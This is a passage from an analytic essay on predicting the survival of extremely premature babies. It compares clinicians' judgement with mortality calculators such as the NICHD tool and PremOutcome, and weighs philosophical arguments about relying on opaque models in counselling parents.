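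The score and the clinicians' estimates also seem to have reflected partly different things. When Richardson and colleagues first tested SNAP, on 1,643 admissions, its correlation with doctors' own estimates of the risk of death was 0.65. Squaring that gives 0.42, so more than half of the variation in the doctors' estimates was unrelated to the score. The correlation cannot show whether the unrelated part was insight or noise. Lantos examined what staff intuition adds to a severity score in *What Do Clinical Intuitions of Non-Survival Add to the Predictive Power*, and gave his answer in the subtitle, *It Depends on When You Ask*. The Chicago figures fit that answer, because both the score and the staff predicted less well as the weeks passed. Good predictions on the day of birth are therefore weak evidence that either the score or the staff will predict well on day ten.

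### The surprise question in Barcelona

Palliative care doctors sometimes ask themselves whether they would be surprised if a patient died within the next year. If not, the patient may need palliative care. Asenjo, Soler-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the surprise question as a tool for predicting death*, put this "surprise question" to 51 neonatologists at a Barcelona hospital. The doctors answered it for 262 babies in intensive care at admission, seven days or 28 days, and more than once for some babies. Eighteen of the babies died within a year.

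At admission, the doctors answered for 201 babies, and said of 48 that they would not be surprised if the baby died. Nine of those 48 died, a positive predictive value of 19%. The value was 26% at seven days and 21% at 28 days. Of the other 153 babies at admission, four died (2.6%). (The counts are calculated from the published percentages.) Babies the doctors had flagged were about seven times as likely to die as the others, but about four in five of them lived.

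None of this shows that the doctors were too pessimistic. A doctor can truthfully say that a death wouldn't surprise her when she thinks the risk is 20%, and the question is meant to flag more babies than will die. Anyone who reads her answer as a prediction of death is misreading it. Of the babies whose death would have been a surprise, 97% survived, but this is less impressive given that 93% of all the babies did. Asenjo and colleagues think day seven may be the best time to ask. However, only 12 of the babies assessed that day died, and the uncertainty interval for the 26% runs from about 13% to 43%, so the data can't reliably show which day is best.

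### Different estimates for the same unborn baby

The staff in both hospitals knew the babies, but doctors and nurses often have to advise parents before the birth, when they have only a few facts from the pregnancy. Wood, Di Stefano and colleagues (2021), in *Individualised decision making*, surveyed 336 UK consultants, trainee doctors and specialist nurses about such cases. Each respondent read descriptions of five women in labour at 22 to 25 weeks and estimated each baby's chance of survival with active treatment.

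The estimates ran from 5% to 90%. One case was a small boy at 23 weeks and four days of pregnancy. His mother was in a local hospital and had not received steroids, which help a baby's lungs mature before birth. A quarter of the respondents gave an estimate of 10% or lower for him, and another quarter gave 40% or higher.

Everyone had read the same description, so differences between babies cannot explain the differences in their answers. Goldberg removed this same inconsistency when he replaced his psychologists with regressions. The cases were invented, so there are no outcomes to check the answers against, but answers so far apart cannot all be close to the truth. Parents might choose differently depending on who was on duty.

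The median answers were much more sensible than many of the individual ones. In three of the five cases, they were within seven percentage points of the estimate from the main US calculator. In the other two, which had mostly unfavourable risk factors, they were 10 and 15 points more optimistic. Wood and colleagues suggest that the respondents may not have fully accounted for those factors.

In *Estimation of neonatal outcome and perinatal therapy use*, an older survey, obstetricians and paediatricians erred in the other direction, underestimating survival at every week of gestation from 24 to 35. The obstetricians who underestimated survival also said they would give steroids less often, so their pessimism could have worsened the babies' outlook.

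### The US calculator

Many American clinicians begin the conversation with parents by using a calculator from the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD), a US government research institute. It is a logistic regression with five inputs: completed weeks of pregnancy (from 22 to 25), birth weight, sex, whether the baby is a single baby or a twin or triplet, and whether the mother received steroids. Before the birth, clinicians have to enter an estimated weight. Researchers developed the current version from nearly 5,000 babies born between 2006 and 2012. NICHD's *About the Data* shows what happened to those babies, grouped by the calculator's prediction:

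| Predicted survival if treated | Babies | Not actively treated | Actively treated | Survived, of those treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | 63 | 63 | 0 | – |
| 6–10% | 284 | 278 | 6 | 0 |
| 11–20% | 282 | 192 | 90 | 9 (10%) |
| 21–40% | 596 | 73 | 523 | 155 (30%) |
| 41–60% | 988 | 12 | 976 | 478 (49%) |
| 61–80% | 1,601 | 2 | 1,599 | 1,173 (73%) |
| Over 80% | 979 | 0 | 979 | 826 (84%) |

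From the fourth row down, predictions and results agree well, as expected, because researchers built the model on these same babies. In the top rows, hospitals treated only 6 of the 347 babies with a predicted survival of 10% or less, so there are almost no outcomes to check those predictions against.

The baby in the invented case, with a 20% chance of survival on his model, would fall in the third row. Nine of the 90 treated babies in that row (10%) survived, but with so few babies the true rate could be from about 5% to 18%. Nobody knows how many of the 192 untreated babies would have survived with treatment. If doctors mainly treated the babies who looked strongest, 10% is too high an estimate for the rest.

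Parents weighing the harm of failed treatment may also want to know how long that treatment lasts. Of the 90 treated babies, 39 died on the day they were born. Among those who died later, the median age at death was ten days. The table of disabilities lists moderate or severe impairment in 78% of this group's survivors at about two years old, but that percentage is based on nine children at most.

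NICHD advises using the calculator only within a few hours of birth, because other facts may predict better after that. It also warns that the tool "cannot predict outcomes for any individual infant". The calculator can still help parents by giving them the survival rate among babies who share the same five facts.

### Testing the calculator on other babies

External validation of the calculator began with other American hospitals and has since extended to babies in other countries and from later years. Yeo, Safi and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction of outcomes of extremely low gestational age newborns in Australia and New Zealand*, used a version from before the 2020 update. Kwok, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and validating an explainable digital mortality prediction tool*, tested the current version on babies in England and Wales. George Saade reported the most recent test,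 for a US research network, in abstract 1091 of *Poster Session 4* (2026), a collection of conference abstracts on pregnancy.

| Where and when the babies were born | Number | AUC for death |
|---|---|---|
| US hospitals, 2006–2012 | about 45,000 | 0.74 |
| US hospitals, 2013–2016 | about 26,000 | 0.73 |
| Australia and New Zealand, 2009–2010 (Yeo and colleagues) | 714 | 0.65 |
| England and Wales, 2018–2020 (Kwok and colleagues) | 2,577 | 0.70 |
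| US trial, 2017–2021 (Saade) | 56 | 0.75 |

Extremely premature babies are harder to rank by risk than newborns of all sizes, so the calculator's lower AUCs (all well below SNAPPE-II's 0.91) do not show that it is the worse model. In Australia and New Zealand, Yeo and colleagues found the calculator only marginally better than gestational age alone.

Saade concludes that the calculator's estimates "remain valid", but 56 babies are too few to establish this. The babies came from a trial of a device to prevent premature birth, and 42 of them survived. With only 14 deaths, the interval for the AUC runs from 0.58, barely better than guessing, to 0.87. Average survival was slightly higher than the calculator predicted. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss an error that would matter to parents. The discrepancy was clearest among babies whose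 mothers described themselves as non-Hispanic Black. These babies' survival was 87%, compared with a predicted 63%. Even this finding needs a larger study, since the subgroup was only part of the 56.

The studies' findings also differ for babies with very good or very bad predictions. Saade found that the calculator overestimated survival where it was low and underestimated it where it was high, but in Yeo and colleagues' data its predictions were too extreme. Among babies with a predicted risk of death below 20%, about 28% died. Among those with a predicted risk of death or impairment above 80%, 69% died or had an impairment. Doctors therefore have no general rule for correcting an extreme prediction.

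In England and Wales the calculator predicted too many deaths. Kwok and colleagues express the error as −0.35 on the scale of the regression's total, *s*. If the error were the same at every level of risk, a predicted 80% risk of death would correspond to a true risk of about 74%, so the baby's chance of survival would be about 26% instead of 20%. This correction would change the decision for parents who would want treatment only if the chance of survival were at least 25%.

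Survival depends on the hospital as well as the baby. In the American data, the hospital of birth contributed about as much to predicting survival as gestational age did. VermontBiz's *NIH-funded research team updates online tool for extremely preterm infant outcomes* reports that hospitals in the network that supplied the validation data can obtain estimates for their own unit. Differences between countries can be even larger. In *Factors associated with survival of extremely preterm infants* (2026), a study from one Chinese centre, 46% of babies born before 28 weeks died, compared with about 20% of babies born at 23 to 27 weeks in Kwok and colleagues' most recent English and Welsh data. A model well calibrated in one of these places would be badly wrong in the other.

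### PremOutcome, a tool for England and Wales

Kwok and colleagues also developed their own tool, PremOutcome, from the records of 25,902 babies born at 23 to 27 weeks and admitted to 185 neonatal units between 2010 and 2020. About a fifth of the babies died before going home. The researchers developed the model on births up to 2017 and tested it on those from 2018 to 2020. They tried nine methods on the same nine facts, all known at birth or shortly after. On the test babies, a neural network and two other complex methods reached an AUC of 0.757, and logistic regression reached 0.746. They chose logistic regression because clinicians know and can interpret it.

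The readable model's AUC was therefore about 0.01 lower, meaning that it ranked about one more pair of babies in a hundred wrongly. With these inputs, a hospital gives up little accuracy by using a model it can inspect. Kwok and colleagues doubt that any method will do much better without information about what happens to the baby after birth. Some monitors track such information, and researchers have run a randomised trial of one that analyses heart rate. A more complex model might gain more from such data than it did from nine facts about the birth.

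PremOutcome's main advantage over older British models was calibration. Two of them ranked the test babies by risk just as well but predicted too many deaths, probably in part because survival had improved since their developers collected the data. PremOutcome also overestimated risk when Kwok and colleagues tested it on 1,051 babies from a trial in Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Canada, where its AUC was 0.73. It did the same in parts of England and Wales with low death rates, and for babies of Black mothers, although a quarter of the test records did not give the mother's ethnicity. For the most premature babies it may predict too few deaths, because the data leave out babies who died before they reached a neonatal unit.

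One of the published examples is close to the invented case. For a boy born at exactly 24 weeks who weighs 600 grams, whose mother had no steroids and gave birth in a hospital without neonatal intensive care, the tool shows a 70% risk of death. The interval of 67% to 72% describes how precisely the model estimates the average risk for such babies. This boy's own risk could differ from that average by much more. The tool also shows that the risk would have been 45% if his mother had received a full course of steroids and given birth in a hospital with intensive care.

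The regression can't establish that steroids and the right hospital would have cut his risk by 25 points. A woman who receives no steroids has often arrived too late in labour to have them, and babies born that quickly may differ in other ways. Kwok and colleagues describe the tool's explanations as "technical" and say that they still need to examine the tool for causal reasoning.

Parents of premature babies helped design the tool in two focus groups, which the researchers organised with the charity Spoons. The parents said that knowing which factors had contributed to a baby's risk would help them share in decisions, and the tool displays those factors on screen. A consultant who used it could therefore tell parents more than the bare 80% in the invented case, but she still could not tell them how anything she had seen at the bedside should change that figure.

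### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have tested clinicians and a current mortality model on the same newborn babies. Kwok and colleagues say it is unclear how PremOutcome compares with clinical judgement. The Chicago study included both clinicians and a score, but the score was a measure of illness from the early 1990s, and the babies received 1990s care.

In the nearest recent comparison, *Machine-Learning Models Outperform Clinicians in Predicting Postnatal Growth Failure* (2026), nine neonatologists predicted which very small babies would fail to grow properly, rather than which would die. Their AUC was 0.51, no better than guessing, and they identified only 16% of the babies who did fail to grow. They also agreed little with one another. This result is a reason not to assume that specialists can predict every outcome on their own wards. But predicting growth over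 several weeks is different from predicting death, and clinicians get more obvious signs that a baby may be dying.

It is therefore unproven that the model predicts better than the consultant for the decision in the invented case. A validation study measures how accurate the model is, but without a matching record of her predictions, nobody can say which of the two is usually closer. The general evidence in favour of formulas gives some reason to expect the model to be more accurate, but the Danish nurses predicted adult deaths as well as a score did, which is a reason for doubt.

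The case for relying on a calculator is stronger before the birth. The clinician then has few facts that the calculator lacks, and the UK survey shows that professionals given the same facts can make very different estimates. A locally calibrated model is then a better starting point than one person's unaided estimate. Once the consultant has examined the baby and seen how he responds to treatment, she has information that neither PremOutcome nor the US calculator uses. Her estimate of 50% might then be better than the model's, or it might only reflect the kind of variation between professionals seen in the survey.

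Hospitals could test consultants' predictions against the tool's by having consultants write down each baby's percentage risk of death before they open the tool, then comparing both figures with the outcomes. One unit would need a long time to do this alone. If it had 30 such babies a year and a fifth of them died, it would record only six deaths a year, so many units would have to pool their results.

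### Where the parents decide

In the UK, the estimate also affects who makes the decision. A 2019 framework from the British Association of Perinatal Medicine sorts babies by their chance of either dying or surviving with severe disability. Above 90%, the risk is "extremely high" and the framework recommends comfort care. Below 50%, the risk is "moderate" and it recommends active treatment. Between those limits, in the British form of the grey zone, the risk is "high" and the decision should follow the parents' wishes.

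The invented baby would probably be in the parents' zone on either estimate. With the model's 80% risk of death, his combined risk would exceed 90% only if more than half of the survivors among such babies had severe disabilities. With the consultant's 50%, it would exceed 90% only if more than four-fifths did. If no more than half of survivors have severe disabilities, the parents would decide in either case, but the risk of death they are told beforehand would depend on which estimate is used.

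The professionals in Wood and colleagues' survey did not treat the bands as strict rules. For the boy at 23 weeks and four days, 91% put the risk in the top band, for which the framework recommends comfort care. Wood and colleagues report that only 37% of those respondents would provide it, but also that 58% of all respondents would plan it. If roughly the same people answered both questions, the figures are incompatible, because the 58% would have to include more than half of those who chose the top band. On either figure, at least a third of the people who judged his risk extremely high would not have chosen comfort care.

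The respondents' willingness to defer to parents is clearer. Of those who would advise comfort care for this boy, 92% would give active treatment if the parents asked for it. But of those who planned to treat the small twin boys at 25 weeks in another case, only 29% would agree to comfort care at the parents' request. Answers to a questionnaire may not match what people do on a labour ward, but these suggest that parents who want treatment can usually get it even when the predicted outcome is very poor, while parents who don't want it may be overruled when the predicted outcome is moderately good.

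### What parents do with a survival figure

Parents do not always base decisions about resuscitation on doctors' predictions. In *Values Parents Apply to Decision-Making Regarding Delivery Room Resuscitation for High-Risk Newborns* (2008), Boss, Hutton and colleagues interviewed 26 mothers whose babies had died after extremely premature birth or with lethal abnormalities. Predictions of death and disability had not been central to their decisions. Most of the mothers had been guided by religion, spirituality and hope. The sample is small, all the mothers were bereaved, and their memories may have changed since the birth.

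A mother who thinks any chance of life is worth taking may also believe a figure and still set it aside, because she has no use for a more exact estimate. Other parents may doubt that the figure applies to their child. Whether they can rationally doubt this is a philosophical question that researchers can't answer by interviewing parents.

Many parents do want the information. According to Kwok and colleagues, the expectant parents in Sullivan and colleagues' *Advice to Clinicians From Expectant Parents at Extreme Prematurity* (2024) preferred personalised counselling that balanced hope with realism and let them share in the decision. A percentage based on their own baby's weight, sex and gestation makes counselling more personal, but the balance between hope and realism depends on how the doctor presents that percentage.

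The way a prediction is presented can affect what people choose. In *Message Framing and Perinatal Decisions*, Haward, Murphy and Lorenz (2008) asked volunteers to imagine a delivery at 23 weeks. Those told the chance of survival were more likely to choose resuscitation than those told the equivalent chance of death. The volunteers were not in labour, and real parents may have more or less time to ask questions. But the screen in the invented case shows an 80% chance of death, and the baby's parents might choose differently if it showed a 20% chance of survival.

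## Philosophical arguments: is a proven record of accuracy enough?

If researchers ran the missing comparison between consultants and a current mortality model, and the model's estimates proved closer to the outcomes, the consultant in the invented case would know that the model usually predicts better than doctors like her. She still could not see how it arrived at 80% for this baby. Philosophers disagree about whether the model's record alone would justify her using the figure.

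Holm (2023) names the two main positions in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. On the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using an opaque model's output if the model has passed the kind of tests that medicine requires of drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, she is justified only if she also gets an explanation of why the model produced that output. The two views conflict when a model is well tested but unexplained. Both could be wrong if a clinician needs more than a good record but doesn't need an explanation.

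Holm quotes defenders of the Validation View who want tests on as many different populations as possible and evidence that patients do better when clinicians use the system. The model in the invented case does not yet meet this standard, because it has passed only a test of its predictions on babies outside its development data.

### The comparison with drugs

The best-known argument for relying on a record is that doctors already do so when they prescribe. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues against requiring a system, or the expert using it, to be able to show how its advice follows from causal knowledge. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, a critique by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, quotes his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise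 mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. On this argument, if good results can justify prescribing lithium, they should also justify using a neural network.

London also thinks that insisting on simple models can harm patients if those models are less accurate, because they will make more mistakes. In his view, a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for the harm.

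Other defenders point out that people are opaque too. John Zerilli and co-authors observe that people are often wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. The consultant may be unable to say exactly what makes this baby look vigorous. If opacity ruled out relying on the model's 80%, it would seem to rule out relying on much of the judgment behind her own 50% too.

The comparison with drugs has two weaknesses. A drug trial compares what happens to patients who take the drug with what happens to those who don't, while most tests of prediction models measure only whether the predictions were accurate. Aspirin also acts on body chemistry that is much the same everywhere, whereas the US calculator for premature babies was less accurate at ranking babies by risk in Australia and predicted too many deaths in England and Wales. A good record from another country is therefore weaker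 evidence for a model than for a drug.

Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, draw a different lesson from prescribing. A doctor need not know how chemists make a drug, but she must know whom it suits, whom it endangers and what harm it can do. The equivalent for a model would be knowing which patients it was tested on and the conditions under which it fails. Few doctors learn this about the software they use. These differences show that the consultant needs a better record than most models have, and needs to know what is in it, but they do not show that she needs an explanation of the 80%.

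### Reliability as a reason for belief

The comparison with drugs doesn't explain why a record should justify belief. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, explain this with reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing there is a tree in front of her without knowing anything about the retina. Durán and Nico Formanek had already applied this theory to computer simulations, calling the result "computational reliabilism", and Durán and Jongsma extend it to medical AI. In their example, hospital staff may trust the chemotherapy dose that an opaque program calculates because the program usually gets doses right.

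They take over four indicators of whether a program is reliable:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification compares the program's solutions with known solutions, and validation compares its results with data from the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of how they built it.
- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** This covers how people have designed, coded and run such programs, and how well that has worked.
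- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists in the field judge the system and what it produces.

The model in the invented case has had some validation. To test its robustness, researchers could rebuild it with a different method and see whether the baby's risk stays near 80%. If it dropped to 60%, the consultant would have much less reason to abandon her own estimate. The unit could also keep a record of the model's past predictions, and neonatologists could judge whether its inputs make medical sense. Durán and Jongsma stress that such judgements are local, noting that the cancer program Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

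Their position on transparency is inconsistent. They first say that computational reliabilism does not require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. The first claim fits the rest of their argument better. They point out that users also cannot follow the workings of a program built to make an opaque model understandable. Trusting its explanations therefore requires the same kind of evidence as trusting the model.

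The theory is hard to apply to the baby for two reasons. First, unlike a chemotherapy dose, an estimate of 80% cannot be right or wrong about a single baby, so "usually right" has to mean that the model is well calibrated, at least for babies with predictions near 80%. Second, "the process" whose reliability matters can be described in many ways. It could be the model's use on all premature babies, on boys born at 24 weeks, or on this unit's babies this year, and it might be reliable under one description but not another. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and reliabilists have not agreed on a solution.

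A record is also only as reliable as the outcomes researchers used to score it. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, discusses software that classifies bone marrow cells, a task on which experienced specialists disagree. A score of 94% on this task means 94% agreement with one set of expert labels. A mortality model's record is easier to interpret because nobody disputes whether a baby died. But Gitau also warns that an average over all test cases can hide consistent failure in one kind of case, and this applies to mortality models too.

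Durán and Jongsma defend opaque models, but they reject the Validation View as Holm states it. They think a reliable program can justify a belief without justifying an action. In one of their examples, an algorithm detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection. To be safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. All of them could accept the algorithm's result. By the same reasoning, the consultant could believe the 80% and still have to work out with the parents what to do.

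### What a recommendation leaves out

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch expect AI systems to surpass doctors in accuracy, reliability and knowledge. They accept that doctors would then have a prima facie duty (one that holds unless something outweighs it) to align their verdicts with the system's. But they worry that doing so with an opaque system would damage patient-centred care.

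Their example is a woman with breast cancer. An opaque system ranks her possible treatments, recommends removing both breasts and lists the side effects to expect. Her doctor knows that the system is very accurate but cannot tell her why it recommends this operation over the alternatives. Holm uses the example to defend the Explanation View. In shared decision-making, doctor and patient are supposed to deliberate together on the same information, and the woman needs an explanation that her doctor doesn't have. The system's record may give the doctor good reason to think the recommendation is right, but it gives the woman little to discuss.

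Holm's conclusion is narrower than the Explanation View. He allows that a clinician may sometimes defer to a system because of its record alone, but he thinks she also needs an explanation when she and the patient should share the decision. The choice between active treatment and comfort care is one such decision.

When the woman asks why the system prefers this operation, she may want to know what it counts as a good result. If it ranks treatments by years of life, and she cares more about avoiding major surgery, she can reject the ranking without doubting any of the predictions behind it. The hospital could tell her what the ranking measures without knowing how the network works internally. Durán and Jongsma make the related argument that a lack of choice, rather than opacity, threatens patients' autonomy. They would have the system show several suitable treatments, with the risks of each.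 Gerdes argues in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare* that rigorous validation can help meet the need for explainability in shared decisions.

The woman may also want to know which facts about her led the system to predict that this operation would work best, and a better list of options would not tell her that. The prediction might depend on a gene she carries, or mainly on her age, and knowing which could affect whether she thinks the prediction fits her case. The replies do not refute this part of Holm's argument.

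It applies less strongly to the baby, because his model estimates a risk and his parents weigh the outcomes. They might still want to know which facts about him raised the estimate, but telling them would not guarantee a good conversation. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* warns that a precise score or a fluent explanation can end the discussion too early. It judges success by whether patients can understand a proposal, influence it and see how they could revisit it later.

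### When the explanation is unreliable

Explanations of opaque models usually come from a second program that describes the model's behaviour after the fact. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) mention methods such as highlighting the important words in a text. For a scan, the second program may produce a heat map that colours the areas that mattered most to the result.

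A heat map shows which area of an image affected the model's prediction, but not which features of that area did. Holm reports the worry that clinicians will assume they were the features they would have looked for themselves. A radiologist who suspects a tumour may then take the map as confirmation, even though the prediction was based on something else in the same place.

Critics also object that these explanations may be false. The second program only approximates the model, so its explanations can include factors that played no part in the prediction. The baby's parents might hear that his low weight explains the 80%, when the network's output depended mostly on how early he was born. Low weight and early birth usually go together, so nobody would notice the mistake.

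Holm replies that useful explanations are often inaccurate in detail. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as points that do not attract one another. No real gas is like that, yet the law helps people understand how gases behave. But physicists also know when the law breaks down, for example at very high pressure. Holm accepts that explanations of AI would have to meet the standard of such tested scientific models. The explanations would then need a proven record of their own, so a clinician who distrusts such records cannot avoid relying on one by asking for an explanation.

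Even an accurate explanation may not help a doctor decide whether to believe an algorithm's output. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish explaining a judgement (describing how someone reached it) from justifying it (showing that it is a good one). If a program highlights the parts of a breast scan that led it to classify a woman as high-risk, a physician who disagrees has little more reason to accept the classification. Whether explanations help clinicians notice wrong advice is an empirical question.

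Hatherley and colleagues prefer models designed to be understandable, even if they are somewhat less accurate. They argue that a prediction helps a patient only through what doctors and patients do with it. In an invented example, an opaque model could correct 20 mistakes per 1,000 patients if doctors always followed its good advice, and an interpretable model could correct 16. If doctors follow good advice from the opaque model half the time and from the interpretable one three-quarters of the time, the opaque model corrects 10 mistakes and the interpretable one 12. Hatherley and colleagues therefore suggest that a preference for accurate but opaque systems could be a lethal prejudice too.

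The example covers only good advice. Doctors who find a model easy to understand might also follow more of its bad advice, which could cancel the gain. So the argument shows that a less accurate model could serve patients better, but not how often it does.

They also doubt that an interpretable model has to be much less accurate. PremOutcome supports this, since its interpretable regression ranked babies almost as well as a neural network. The choice between a simple model and a complex one is harder with scans or continuous monitoring, where the simple model may miss much of what the complex one can use.

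### How much of her own view should the consultant keep?

Even if the record justifies taking the algorithm's estimate of 80% seriously, the consultant has to decide what to do with her own estimate of 50%. One answer is preemption. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, writing about commands and laws, argued that an authority's directive replaces the reasons on which it is based instead of being added to them. Linda Zagzebski later applied this idea to belief. Pozzi and colleagues quote a similar definition from Arnon Keren, in which an authority's statement gives the listener a reason to disregard other relevant evidence.

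The argument for preemption starts from the authority's better record. Someone who overrides a more reliable adviser whenever she disagrees makes the same mistakes she would have made alone. Unless she can tell which disagreements she is right about, she would do better to follow the adviser every time. The conditions under which she can do better than that can be worked out mathematically.

Jennifer Lackey objects that a person who has set aside all her own reasons has no way to recognise an outrageous verdict. She prefers a total-evidence view, which treats experts as advisers whose opinions are evidence to be weighed with any other evidence one has. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) adapts this view to machines. Under the adapted view, a user treats an AI system's output as "a contributory reason" for a belief and combines it with her own reasons. She must also keep checking the system's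 reliability.

Raz partly answered objections like Lackey's by distinguishing large mistakes from clear ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, only one of which is a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, anyone can see that the answer is wrong without doing the sum. Similarly, a consultant who saw that the software had recorded a weight of seven kilograms for a baby born at 24 weeks could reject its prediction without having her own view of the baby's chances. But the invented case contains no such obvious error.

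On a strict preemptive view, the consultant should tell the parents 80% and ignore how vigorous the baby seems, which would discard information the model never had. On the total-evidence view, she should use his vigour but avoid counting other facts twice. Her 50% and the model's 80% both already reflect his weight, sex and gestation, so if she lowers the 80% because he is heavy for his age, she is using his weight a second time.

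Preemption is therefore a good policy only for facts the model has already used. To identify those facts, the consultant needs a list of the model's inputs, but not an explanation of how the model combined them. A hospital can provide such a list even for a neural network.

She also needs to know how strongly the missing fact predicts survival. In the earlier example of 100 babies with an 80% risk of death, the consultant picked out 20 as vigorous, and 10 of those died. So 10 of the 20 survivors were vigorous (50%), compared with 10 of the 80 babies who died (12.5%), which makes vigour four times as common among survivors. Dividing the whole group's 4 to 1 odds of death by four gives odds of 1 to 1 for the vigorous babies, or a 50% risk. If vigour were only twice as common among survivors, the odds would be 2 to 1 and the risk 67%. The total-evidence view allows the consultant to use what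 she has seen, but her 50% is correct only if vigour is a very strong sign of survival.

### Disagreeing with a more reliable adviser

Philosophers have studied disagreement mostly between "epistemic peers", people with the same evidence who are equally good at judging it. In a well-known example from David Christensen, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One calculates $43 each and the other $45. Christensen thinks that both should become much less confident in their answers. Neither may dismiss the other's answer just because it differs from her own, since that would assume her own answer is right. She needs an independent reason, such as knowing that her friend has had too much wine.

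Some philosophers hold that the friend who did the sum correctly may keep her answer, because the evidence supports it. This view is of little help to the consultant, who cannot check which estimate is correct before the outcome is known.

Adam Elga's version of the conciliatory view also covers advisers who are better than you. It says that your confidence in your answer after a disagreement should equal how likely you would have thought yourself to be right, before the disagreement, if the two of you disagreed in circumstances like these. With a peer, that probability is one half. In one of the earlier invented examples, the model was right in 60 of 100 disagreements with doctors, so a doctor should be 40% confident in her own forecast. In the other, the model was right in 22 of 24, so she should be about 8% confident. Applying Elga's rule therefore requires a record of disagreements, not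 just of average accuracy.

What that rule recommends depends on which cases count as "circumstances like these". The consultant might be wrong in most of her disagreements with the model but right in most of those where she has seen something at the bedside that the model lacks. Her reason for keeping some of her own view would then be independent in Christensen's sense, because it concerns what information she and the model had, not which answer seems right to her.

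Grote and Keeling describe a "peer model" of working with an algorithm. One version averages the clinician's probabilities with the algorithm's, which gives 65% for the baby. Averaging treats both sources as equally good. If the algorithm deserved three times as much weight as the consultant, the result would be 72.5%.

Grote and Keeling also show that averaging a clinician's and an algorithm's judgments can sacrifice accuracy. They imagine an algorithm that grades knee pain from X-rays with 90% accuracy for Black patients and 70% for white patients, and a clinician with the opposite pattern. They estimate that averaging the two gives 80% accuracy for everyone. If the clinician instead defers whenever her own confidence is low and the algorithm's is high, accuracy could reach 90% for both groups, provided that confidence is a good guide to accuracy for both the clinician and the algorithm.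 This suggests that the consultant should focus less on finding a fair compromise than on learning which estimate is better for babies like this one.

Pozzi and colleagues question whether the idea of a peer fits a machine. Christensen's tests for a peer include intelligence and freedom from bias, which hardly apply to software. In Pozzi and colleagues' imaginary case of the patient with a clot in the lung, the system can compare thousands of similar patients, while the doctor can see this patient and hear his worries. The two can disagree without either having made an error, because each may have part of the relevant evidence.

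Pozzi and colleagues also criticise a rule that Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed in 2022, under which a doctor whose diagnosis conflicts with an AI system's must ask another doctor. There may be no time to ask, and the other doctor may disagree with both. The rule also ignores cases where the doctor and the system agree but are both wrong. Pozzi and colleagues call this "false confirmation", a term from Rosenbacke and co-authors. Hanhart and Zohar likewise want clinicians to examine agreement as carefully as disagreement.

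These objections are weaker in the baby's case if there are a few hours to decide. A second neonatologist can then examine him and judge whether he is unusually vigorous, which is the fact in dispute. If the consultant had also first estimated 80%, using the same few facts as the model, she would have learned little from the match.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that medicine should not have one standard procedure for every disagreement. Their conclusion is more convincing for choosing treatments, where people can reasonably weigh the dangers differently, than for estimating risks. With data on enough babies, researchers could compare different ways of combining a consultant's estimate with a model's and see which predicts deaths most accurately.

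### One baby and many

Parents and doctors often object that nothing can be learned about one patient from a statistic about others. Hanhart and Zohar give a careful version of this objection. They describe a trainee eye doctor with a 58-year-old diabetic patient. An automated system has examined a photograph of the patient's retina and found no disease that needs referral. In its main trial, the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Hanhart and Zohar say that the trainee cannot learn from the trial or the regulator's approval whether to rely on this particular result, because the system was tested on a population and the doctor has to make a decision about one person. They think no improvement in the data would remove this mismatch.

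The consultant's 50% also comes from other babies, the ones she has treated or read about, and so does the evidence for every drug on the unit. If that ruled out relying on the system, it would rule out most of medicine. Meehl answered the objection by imagining a game of Russian roulette in which the player will pull the trigger only once and can choose between a revolver holding one bullet and a revolver holding five. He cannot know from the statistics whether he will live, but he still has an excellent reason to choose the first revolver.

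The objection does raise a real problem, which philosophers call the reference-class problem. Every patient belongs to many groups, and the death rate differs between them. This baby is a boy born at 24 weeks, a patient of this hospital and, according to the consultant, unusually vigorous. The model's 80% is the rate for one such group. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. The members of a narrower group are more like the baby, but there are fewer of them, and when there are too few the rate mostly reflects chance.

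The consultant's disagreement with the model is a claim about such a narrower group. If she can support it, she has a good reason to depart from 80%. "He is an individual, not a statistic" is not a good reason, because it is true of every baby and doesn't indicate whether the true risk is higher or lower.

Hanhart and Zohar's practical advice fits this reply better than their objection does. They want clinicians to be able to say which population a system was tested on, whether the patient belongs to it, and when they would not rely on its output. They also point out that a doctor's errors depend on things like tiredness and vary from patient to patient, whereas a model that does badly on one group does so in every hospital that uses it. If the developers had few babies like this one in their data, the consultant should rely on the prediction less, however good the model's overall record.

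They separate trust from reliance for the same reason. They define trusting a system as relying on it while relaxing checks on its reliability. They think that developers, regulators and hospitals can deserve trust because they can answer for what they do. A clinician should rely on a single output only as far as they can justify for that patient. So even after the hospital has decided to buy the software, the consultant still has to ask whether the baby resembles those in the tests.

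### What parents may believe

The parents have no medical estimate of their own and little evidence to add to the model's. They therefore end up close to the model's estimate whether they replace their own evidence with it, under preemption, or combine the two, under the total-evidence view.

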